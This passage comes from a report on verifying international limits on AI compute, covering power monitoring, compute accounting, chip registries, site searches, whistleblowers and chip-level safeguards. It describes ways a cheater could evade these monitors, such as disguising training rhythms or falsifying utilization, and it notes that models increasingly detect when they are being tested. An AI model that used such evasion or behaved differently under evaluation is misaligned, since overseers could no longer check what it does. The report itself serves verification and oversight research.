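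In tests on simulated power data, the method found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Of eight kinds of disguise, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was effective. The strongest version hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still caught 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small experiments, training with this disguise also needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

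The main weakness of this study is its simulated data, especially for inference, where Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of power draw. The method also assumes that the chips work in sync. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in power draw, and data centers may install them anyway to protect the grid, so the Verifier might need a second meter behind the batteries. Some innocent work also has a regular rhythm. And if the Prover may train some models in the same building, detecting the rhythm of training is little evidence of hidden computing.

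None of the four studies tested whether undeclared inference with one model can be distinguished from declared inference with another. A Verifier would need to make that distinction to check compliance with the deployment rule discussed earlier, which forbids serving an untested model.

### Making the books balance

Compute accounting compares the total computing used by the declared jobs with what the chips could have done, so it applies to every kind of hidden work. The Prover passes if the unexplained computing is too little for a violation. Reruns of random samples, described in an earlier section, provide evidence for the entries in the ledger, but the Verifier still has to establish the total.

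Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum, and the share they achieve is called utilization. At 40 percent utilization, they perform this much computing in 90 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the Verifier's estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, the Prover could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same amount as the run on 5,000 H100s from the first section. With the safety buffer that Baker and colleagues recommend, each check would have to detect a quarter of that amount, so the estimate would have to be accurate to about 1.3 percent.

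The 216 million chip-hours in this example are easy to count, because inspectors can confirm the number of chips. It is much harder to know how much computing a chip did in each hour. A chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips, and the wait depends on the model, the software and the network. Faults also interrupt the work. Cankaya and colleagues cite 419 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Demand on chips that serve users also rises and falls during the day.

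This gives a dishonest Prover room to exaggerate its inefficiency. If it declares 35 percent utilization when its software achieved 40, the declared work took only seven-eighths of the reported time. In the example, the remaining eighth could hold 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work. The Verifier can rerun samples on the same type of chip and time them, but a small test cluster won't reproduce all the delays of a large one. Text generation leaves even more arithmetic capacity unused, because the chip is mostly waiting for memory. Kimpson's recordings included training that ran alongside inference on the same chip and used this spare capacity.

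A power meter offers an independent estimate, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much it could rule out. They divided the energy E that a chip uses into three parts:

E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E₀

Here C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the average energy each kind takes per operation, and E₀ is overhead, such as the power a chip draws when idle. The Verifier sees only the total, E. Even if it knows C_d from reruns, it has to accept any total that an honest Prover could have produced. The number of hidden operations that could escape notice is therefore at most

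C_h = [(r_max − r_min) C_d + ΔE₀] / r_h

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, and ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

The energy used per operation varies widely. On an Nvidia A100, the choice of number format changed it by a factor of 13.5, and the values of the numbers changed it by a further factor of almost two. Even when the Verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, an operation may take from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The least energy-intensive hidden operations took only 0.51 picojoules. In the worst case, the declared work fills 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The uncertainty about its energy use then leaves enough energy for hidden work equal to 90 percent of capacity, and the uncertainty about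 overhead adds 26 percent.

The total of 1.16 times the chip's capacity is possible because the hidden work can use a simpler number format, which the chip processes twice as fast. This is an upper limit, and a real cheater probably could not reach every extreme at once. Kimpson and colleagues built a cheating schedule that hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. The limit for a Verifier who has only a meter and knows the number format lies between those figures.

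More information lowers the upper limit, as the following table shows. Each row includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the Verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, as a multiple of chip capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy use and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two real model layers that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
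| The chip was in use the whole time, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The improvement in the second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy each operation uses. The Verifier does not yet have a deployable way to determine it, and if the clock speed is unknown, the limit stays near 1.0 even after reruns. An antenna next to the rack might eventually pick up the clock's radio signal. The third row depends on an assumption about what a cheater would compute, which the Verifier cannot check.

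The 100,000 chips in the example have a theoretical capacity of 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. If the lowest limit, 5.9 percent, applied to all of them, it would amount to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost three times the run that the Verifier wants to rule out. Kimpson and colleagues caution that they measured one type of chip and have no formula for a whole facility. Measuring for longer would not solve the problem, because it averages out random errors in the meter, while the main uncertainty is how much energy each operation uses.

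Power readings are more useful for narrower claims. The A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle and about 370 watts when training at full load, so a Verifier with a meter can easily confirm that a chip reported as idle did no heavy work. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) adds that a Verifier could compare meters inside a facility with records from the electricity grid. A gap between the two might mean that some power was going to machines missing from the Prover's list.

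### Wiping memory

A hidden training run has to store its progress. With a common training method, this takes about 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weights and the records that guide later updates. A model with 400 billion weights would need about 6.4 terabytes. If the Verifier could make the Prover erase all the memory in the cluster at unpredictable times, about once a week on average, a 90-day run would lose its progress about 13 times.

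The Verifier needs evidence that the Prover really erased the data. Perito and Tsudik proposed a way to obtain it in 2010 for small embedded devices, called a proof of secure erasure. Applied to a server, it would work like this:

1. The Verifier sends enough random data to fill the server's entire memory. Nobody can compress random data, so there is no room left for anything else.
2. Once the memory is full, the Verifier sends a new random number.
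3. The server returns a hash of that number and the random data together.

The server cannot calculate the hash in advance, because it doesn't have the number yet, and it must still have all the random data to calculate it afterwards. If it had kept 1 percent of its memory for a hidden model, 1 percent of the random data would be missing and the hash would be wrong.

Filling the memory need not take long. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, which would take about 13 seconds to fill over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second. A server's disks might hold 30 terabytes, which would take ten minutes at the same speed. The larger drawback is that permitted work has to stop and reload. The Verifier also has to prevent the server from moving its hidden data to a neighboring machine during the wipe or fetching the random data from one. It could disconnect the server, wipe all the connected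 machines together, or monitor the cables between them.

Wipes work best with network taps. After a wipe, the Prover reloads its declared models through the monitored connection. It would have to reload any hidden model through the same connection, and several terabytes of unexplained data would be hard to overlook.

Repeatedly wiping memory and storage would disrupt long training runs and the continuous use of an undeclared model. It would do little against a job that finishes between two wipes, or against undeclared requests to a declared model, because the operator may legitimately reload that model's weights after each wipe. It also requires a complete inventory of memory and storage, since a hidden training run's progress could be saved on a drive that inspectors had overlooked.

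## How can hidden data centers and hidden projects be found?

Power meters and network taps can reveal hidden computing only in buildings where the Verifier has installed them, so a Prover could avoid them by using an undeclared data center. To meet subgoal 2.B, the Verifier must show that no such data center exists, or at least none with thousands of AI chips. It can follow the chips from the factory, search for the buildings, or find people who know about them. People can also expose the other kinds of violation, since the engineers who train a forbidden model know about it wherever the chips are.

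### Following the chips

Baker and colleagues propose a chain of custody for AI chips, a continuous record of where each chip is and who owns it, from manufacture to destruction. Owners of small quantities might be exempt. The early part of the chain is the easiest to watch because few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating how many chips a factory can produce from its floor area and the number of these machines it has. Inspectors could then compare the estimate with the factory's records. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be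 too large and complex.

Each new chip would get a unique identifier in a registry. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 5,000 of them to an undeclared site. Inspectors choose identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Each chip they choose has a 0.5 percent chance of being missing, so a sample of about 600 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. This works only if the identifiers are hard to copy and the owner cannot move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors. The IAEA has a similar problem with nuclear material and uses numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Seals on server racks could save inspectors from recounting the chips inside.

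Chips could also help confirm their location between visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key and sends it back. Light travels 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, so a reply within that time proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari placed both chip registries and the software version of this location check in the second-best category, "near-term", and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

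A location check can show that a chip sold on one continent is still on that continent, but not which building it is in. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's private key. A chip without an internet connection cannot reply to the check, and the owner of a chip that does not reply would have to show it to an inspector.

### Chips already in circulation

A registry of new chips doesn't cover chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organization Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

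That figure limits how large a hidden cluster could be, but not by much, since a million chips could fill 200 clusters of 5,000. To rule out even one such cluster by accounting alone, states would have to account for more than 99.97 percent of the world's chips. They would also need to know where the chips are. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them, although it looked only for large sites.

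An honest owner can add old chips to the registry when an agreement begins. Smuggled chips are harder to deal with because their owners have a reason to stay hidden. Most evidence of smuggling comes from US export controls. Ansari reports documented cases of buyers evading the controls by having chips re-exported through third countries, but also cites an assessment that the controls are "mostly successful". Customs records can help identify the intermediary countries, and Ansari considers this kind of analysis ready for use. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more chips than their declared data centers need. The United States already checks buyers of defense equipment before and after shipment, in a program called Blue Lantern, and could do the same for chips. None of these methods would reveal chips that stay in the country where they were made.

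If every new chip enters the registry, the stock of hidden chips stops growing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states would then need to search for them only when the agreement begins. But they expect this search to fail before any other part of verification.

### Searching for buildings

A large data center is recognizable from above mostly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this and other signs change with the size of the site, which they measure by the number of H100 chips that would match its computing power. Their figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

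| Size in H100s | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of only 2,000 square meters | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and supermarkets | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

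Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. In the test they rely on, a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is weak evidence for an exact limit, and they acknowledge that it comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

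Even so, the limit is a problem for the schemes described earlier. With the safety buffer that Baker and colleagues recommend, a Verifier worried about a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips should look for clusters of 1,250. Such a site would draw little more than 1 megawatt, so satellite images alone would probably not reveal it. More computing will also fit under the limit over time, because newer chips use less power for the same work. Parshall calculates that one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled servers needs roughly half as much power as H100s with the same computing capacity.

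Infrared images can reveal heat from a building that looks ordinary in a photograph. Drones and aircraft give sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. Building permits, company documents and equipment suppliers' records can point to sites that images miss. Seismic and acoustic sensors might detect the cooling machinery of an underground site, but only from nearby, so they are useful only for checking sites that are already suspected.

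A determined state would try to hide its site from all of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater data centers of that size and finds them technically feasible but demanding, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. A data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be easier to set up. Searching for unusual structures may therefore be less useful than checking ordinary buildings that use a lot of power.

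Undeclared chips could also be in a concealed room of a declared data center. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a facility with its plans and visit during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes.

### Small sites across a country

Developers can spread a training run over many small sites by using methods that need little communication between them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and three co-authors, would require owners to register clusters larger than about 16 H100s. Parshall examined whether records from the US electricity grid could reveal hidden clusters of this size.

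With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, which is too much for a normal home. In a business with its own meter, the constant load would be conspicuous, because most businesses use much less power at night. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a nearly constant load. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro located illegal cannabis farms, which Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each, by comparing readings from customers' meters with readings farther up the grid. The utility reduced electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

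A cluster is harder to find when a larger business on the same meter masks its power use. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, which leaves about 235,000 possible sites in the United States. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP within two years would take about 131 clusters of 16 chips each. If inspectors visited 2,650 randomly chosen sites a year, they would see about 2.25 percent of the possible sites in two years. The chance that they would miss all 131 clusters is 0.9775¹³¹, or about 5 percent.

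Dividing the work among more sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 small clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. If the developer instead put 2,048 chips in one place, fewer than 1,000 sites could hide them, and inspectors would need only 329 visits a year.

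These results apply to a government searching its own country for a private group. Parshall assumes that the grid data are genuine, that every visit to the right site succeeds, and that the clusters run on grid power. A rival state could falsify the data or generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The search would also take far more visits than anything in arms control. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. With so few visits, inspectors need good leads, and many of those would have to come from people.

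### Whistleblowers

More kinds of people could reveal a hidden data center than a false entry in a declaration, because the data center needs builders, technicians, suppliers and accountants as well as AI researchers. A whistleblower program tries to make it safe and worthwhile for them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. According to Scher, it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. In a 2016 case described by Wasil and colleagues, three people received $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money.

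Those whistleblowers had the government on their side. A government that is breaking a treaty may instead punish whistleblowers and monitor their phones and computers to stop them from reporting it. Baker and colleagues therefore consider anonymous internet channels insufficient. They suggest that the Prover regularly send relevant employees to an office that the Verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. Scher adds that an offer of asylum could include the whistleblower's family.

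Employees who don't know of any violation could also help during the visits. In a design by Baker and colleagues, an employee reads the parts of the Prover's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer whose screen neither government's representative can see. An engineer who worked on a job with 8,000 chips might find that the declaration lists only 2,000. The two governments would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose, and the Prover could ask its staff afterwards whether the Verifier had pressed them for secrets. To discourage false reports, the Verifier would pay a reward only after confirming the report independently.

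The Prover could leave the most important people off the list of visitors or send impostors. The Verifier can compare the list with publications, social media and the usual staffing of such projects, and anyone asked to take part in the deception could report it. But this works best for known organizations, because a secret project's staff may not appear in any organization the Verifier knows about.

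### How likely is it that nobody talks?

Suppose n people know enough to expose a violation, and each has a probability q of giving the Verifier a credible report while there is still time to act on it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is

P(silence) = (1 − q)ⁿ

To keep n realistic, the table uses Baker and colleagues' counts of contributors to well-known models, taken from the developers' papers. The values of q are only illustrative.

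| People who know | Comparable group | Chance of silence if q is 0.1% | Chance of silence if q is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A small, carefully chosen team | 98% | 82% |
| 85 | GPT-4's core contributors | 92% | 43% |
| 287 | All listed contributors to GPT-4 | 75% | 6% |
| 529 | All listed contributors to Llama 3 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 1,254 | All listed contributors to Gemini | 29% | Less than 0.001% |

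In the two-state example from the first section, complying was the better choice if the chance of timely detection was above one half. Whistleblowers alone would provide that chance with 69 insiders if q is 1 percent, but only with 693 if q is 0.1 percent. Nobody has measured q for a secret AI project, and it could easily be below 0.1 percent.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A state would choose loyal people, and the same surveillance or fear would affect all of them. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the state's security is good enough to silence everyone. Then the chance of silence cannot fall below 30 percent, however many people take part. With 287 insiders and a q of 1 percent in the remaining cases, the chance of silence is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.06, or about 34 percent, instead of 6 percent.

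The numbers of contributors are also an uncertain guide to how many people could report a violation. They omit most of the people who build and supply data centers, and they include many who might never learn that their work broke a rule. AI agents that take over engineering work will reduce the number of contributors further. Baker and colleagues mention requiring such agents to report violations, but acknowledge that people could remove this behavior. Anyone who did so would become a potential whistleblower.

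### Interviews and lie detection

Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody intends to report one. Inspectors might ask twenty engineers separately what they worked on in March, how many chips they used and who managed the cluster. If the engineers are giving a false story, they have to keep all its details consistent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. An agreed list of topics would help protect secrets unrelated to compliance, as it would with whistleblowers.

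Better lie detection would make interviews more useful, but researchers disagree about whether to pursue it. Scher lists lie detection research as a candidate mechanism and suggests using the technology on AI researchers and on officials who might know about a secret project. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. Existing polygraphs are a poor basis for accusations. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all personnel, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening.

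Even a fairly good lie-detection test would wrongly flag many honest people. Suppose a test detects 80 percent of liars and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. If ten of 1,000 interviewees were lying, it would flag eight liars and 99 honest people. Scher argues that weak signals could still be useful as a reason to investigate further. That is true if the investigation is discreet and fair, but a state that wanted to intimidate its scientists could use the same results as a pretext.

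### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's permission. They recruit sources, intercept communications, break into computers, and follow payments for chips or the hiring of specialists. Scher and Thiergart rated human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

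A country without strong intelligence services could benefit too. In an agreement that included the United States and China, a third country might reasonably expect each to watch the other. But it would struggle to check their accusations, since each has reasons to exaggerate and to protect its sources. On-site inspections can help settle such disputes.

Spying is also more adversarial than an agreed inspection, though states have sometimes accepted parts of it by treaty. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites. Scher and co-authors reuse this language in their draft AI treaty.

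### Ready to use, but how effective?

Many of these methods have been used in other fields for decades. Wasil and colleagues surveyed ten methods, sorted them by the cooperation each one needs, and found precedents for all ten.

| Cooperation needed | Method | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Satellite and aerial images | IAEA inspectors' use of satellite images |
| None from the suspected state | Whistleblowers | US rewards for reporting financial fraud |
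| None from the suspected state | Energy monitoring | Economists' checks of growth figures against energy use |
| None from the suspected state | Customs data | Blue Lantern checks on defense exports |
| None from the suspected state | Financial intelligence | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions |
| Access to sites | Data center inspections | New START inspections |
| Access to sites | Chip factory inspections | Inspections of chemical plants |
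| Access to sites | AI developer inspections | IAEA inspections |
| Rules for chip makers | Chip location tracking | Tracking of nuclear material and medicines |
| Rules for chip makers | Chips that report forbidden use | Nvidia chips that detect cryptocurrency mining |

The first group needs the least new technology, although whistleblowers and energy monitoring would work much better with the suspected state's cooperation. Ansari rates coarse power monitoring, trade data analysis and physical inspections as deployable now, but cites an estimate that security features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

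There is no reliable rate at which whistleblower offices, intelligence agencies or satellite analysts detect AI projects that a state is hiding, because they can count what they find but not what they miss. Precedents show that governments can run such programs, but not how many violations the programs would miss. Wasil and colleagues suggest exercises in which one team plans a hidden project and another works out how to find it. These would expose gaps in a verification scheme, but they could not reproduce the loyalty and fear that stop people from revealing a real project.

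States could therefore set up these methods quickly, but they have little basis for deciding how much to rely on them. Researchers can, however, measure the error rates of the technical checks inside known data centers, but they have not finished building the equipment.

### Rules on research

An agreement might also restrict AI research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips and so weaken any limit on computing. Scher examined how states could verify such restrictions but did not specify which research the restrictions should cover.

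Research is harder to monitor than large-scale training, partly because many innovations need fewer than eight H100s, half the number at which the draft treaty would require registration. Researchers can also carry an idea in their heads or write it in a few lines of code.

Forbidden research can closely resemble permitted work. A power sensor may show that a chip is training a model, but not whether the training tests a new idea. An inspector who reads the code has to judge whether the method is new and where it might lead, which even its inventors may not know.

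The Verifier has other advantages. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI, so states could interview many of them and offer them ways to report violations. A legal ban would discourage most companies and investors. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. A secret team would also eventually want many more chips to test its ideas at scale.

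One of the most promising of Scher's 28 mechanisms relies on this need. Inspectors, or an AI system acting for them, would review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that were unknown when the ban began. A secret team could still discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but using it on a large monitored cluster would risk exposure. The check would fail if the team also had a large hidden cluster.

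Twelve of the mechanisms apply to organizations that declare themselves likely to do sensitive research. These organizations could register their research plans in advance, submit results for review before publication, and let AI systems search their code for forbidden work. The AI systems could report only possible violations and keep the rest of the code private, but inspectors would have to make sure that the AI saw all the code and that nobody had tampered with it. Auditors could also work at the organizations full time, as US nuclear inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

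Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained progress. If an agreement limits both computing and research, models should improve only slowly, so a sudden gain would suggest a violation. But researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities well from the resources that went into it, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats a surprising score only as a reason to investigate. Inspectors also cannot test a model that its developer keeps secret.

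Eight mechanisms are meant to uncover secret projects, including whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence and international search warrants. Searches could turn up the notes and experimental records that researchers usually keep. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective. Governments could abuse some of the other measures, such as monitoring researchers' computers or running sting operations against them, to suppress dissent or legitimate science.

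Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge, and AI systems that can do research on their own would make it harder. A secret project now needs both skilled people and chips, but it will need only the chips once AI systems can replace the people. The draft treaty would therefore need to keep such systems off unmonitored chips, which would require protecting their weights from theft and finding even small clusters.

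## Can rival states trust the same chips and monitoring devices?

Registries and inspectors can establish where AI chips are, and taps and meters can then record what the chips do, but either side may distrust whoever makes this hardware. If an American company made the network taps for a Chinese data center, China, as the Prover, would worry that the taps secretly send out model weights. If a Chinese company made them, the United States, as the Verifier, would worry that they were rigged to hide violations. Buying from a neutral country would not remove either worry, because either government might have infiltrated the factory.

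Both worries are more serious for AI chips, because the chips handle the secrets directly and do the work the Verifier wants to check. Cankaya assumes that a state will never trust a chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. Under that assumption, no two rivals could rely on the same chip. A verification scheme therefore needs either a way to convince both sides to trust the same chip, or a design that doesn't require them to.

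### Chips that report on themselves

In the on-chip layer that Baker and colleagues describe, AI chips produce the evidence themselves. The layer starts with secure boot, which stops a chip from running unapproved software. Many chips already have some version of it as a defense against hackers. It typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a small program and a public key into a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite.
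2. When the chip starts, this program checks that the next piece of software carries a signature made with the matching private key. If the signature is wrong, the chip stops.
3. That software checks the next piece in the same way, and so on until the whole system is running.

Under a treaty, the chip could require each state's signature on its software, so that neither state could change the software alone. The approved software could then issue a workload certificate for every job. The certificate would record facts such as the hashes of the code and data and the number of operations, and would be signed with a private key inside the chip. The Verifier would compare the certificates with the Prover's declaration. Numbering the certificates would expose a missing one, since the Prover would have to explain a jump from 4,017 to 4,019. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually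 leave smaller margins of error than any other layer.

The chip also needs a reliable way to count its operations, and Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest uses counters that Nvidia's H100 already has for operations, memory access, data traffic and power. These counters are meant for debugging, and the chip's firmware (its low-level software) gives access to them, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against someone determined to cheat.

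Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls an essential circuit and holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number and waits for a signed license that matches it, so nobody can reuse an old license. The licenses also give the Verifier an upper limit on how much the chip has computed. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 0.5 percent to the H100's 80 billion. A cheater would have to defeat many blocks, but Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them.

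Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, do the checking with a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor monitors all instructions and data going to or from the AI chip. It could count operations or block a job that breaks an agreed rule, and the parties could change the rule by updating its software. The designers recommend building it from open-source security designs, which both states could study. One enclosed processor is easier to protect than 10,000 exposed blocks, but a single flaw in it could defeat the whole scheme. Ansari adds that no published work has addressed how much it would slow the AI chip. Baker and colleagues classify FlexHEGs as network taps, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

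### Why a capable state could break present versions

Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress. They warn that on-chip features face severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust.

Commercial security features mostly protect a customer from hackers or a dishonest cloud company. Under a treaty, the attacker may be a government that owns the building, has its own laboratories and can keep the chips for years. Cankaya notes that it could practise attacks on copies of the equipment and use only the methods that proved reliable. If it extracted a chip's private key, it could sign certificates for work the chip never did. If it found a flaw in the unchangeable boot program, replacing the chip might be the only complete fix. The government might also get help from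 the manufacturer. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own.

To fix this, Baker and colleagues call for dedicated, open-source and heavily vetted designs for secure boot, Confidential Computing and tamper protection. Chip makers would then have to adopt these designs in their leading products, and owners might have to replace their existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such features and making them widespread would take about five and a half to eight years. Meanwhile, the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI has counted would stay in use.

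Old chips would matter less as new ones outnumbered them. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, today's chips would make up only a sixteenth of it after four years. But they could still do everything they can do now, so an agreement that set a fixed limit on computing would have to account for them. Ansari also sees a risk in waiting, because a universal chip standard is feasible only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that may change before the development work is finished.

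### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

A tamper-proof enclosure keeps an attacker out, for example by erasing the chip's keys when someone cuts into it. A tamper-evident one only shows that someone has opened it, as the IAEA's seals do. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties, because absolute protection against a state is unrealistic and nuclear inspectors manage without it.

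A theory of "covert adversaries" by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell supports this view. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Cankaya summarizes the condition for deterring one as

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose ten times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, any detection probability above 10 percent is enough to deter it. In the two-state example from the first section, the probability had to exceed 50 percent because being caught only restarted the race.

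A state that opened a tamper-evident enclosure the day after an inspection could use a stolen key until the next inspection, so the seals would need frequent checks or a way to raise an alarm remotely. Cankaya doubts that any seal will be enough by itself in the near future, and would add cameras, sensors or guards of diverse backgrounds.

### Looking for hidden changes in a chip

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuit before it leaves the factory, so a rigged chip may need no tampering after delivery. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places this risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. HiPEAC, a European computing network, notes that nobody has conclusively documented a hardware Trojan in practice, although subtle changes are feasible. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful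 Trojan would stay hidden.

Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers hid a Trojan in a chip by altering only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. The change added no components and left the layout as it was, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. This is a serious problem for one of the checks that Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop, scanning a chip to compare its layout with the published design. The scan could expose added circuits but might miss altered dopants.

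*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and countermeasures from chip design to fabrication and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. According to a summary by Cankaya and colleagues, possible attacks include malicious circuit designs bought from other companies, altered dopants, and swapping the piece of silicon inside a chip's package. A software update can't fix any of these. The survey recommends several overlapping checks, with the strictest for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. It also suggests having neutral third parties verify manufacturing and finding ways for companies to share evidence without revealing trade secrets.

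Random sampling can help, but only if a laboratory can recognize a rigged device. Suppose 10 of 1,000 devices are rigged and inspectors take 260 at random for destructive examination. If the laboratory recognizes every rigged device in the sample, it has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it recognizes only one in five, the chance falls to about 41 percent. If only one of the 1,000 devices is rigged, the chance of finding it is 26 percent for the first laboratory and 5 percent for the second.

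Nuclear arms control gives little reason to expect a quick solution. According to Cankaya, researchers in that field have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

### What formal verification can add

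Formal verification can remove some of these doubts. Engineers write a precise statement of what a program or circuit must do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Rival states can each run a checker on their own computers, so they don't have to trust whoever found the proof. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists properties these proofs could guarantee for AI infrastructure, including the isolation of sensitive processes and limits on the data that can leave a system.

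Formal verification used to take experts years, but AI has made it much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Compiled code is what the processor runs, so these proofs don't depend on trusting the compiler. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a specialist working with AI agents describes verifying every layer of a system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for the factory, but does not claim that other researchers could do the same.

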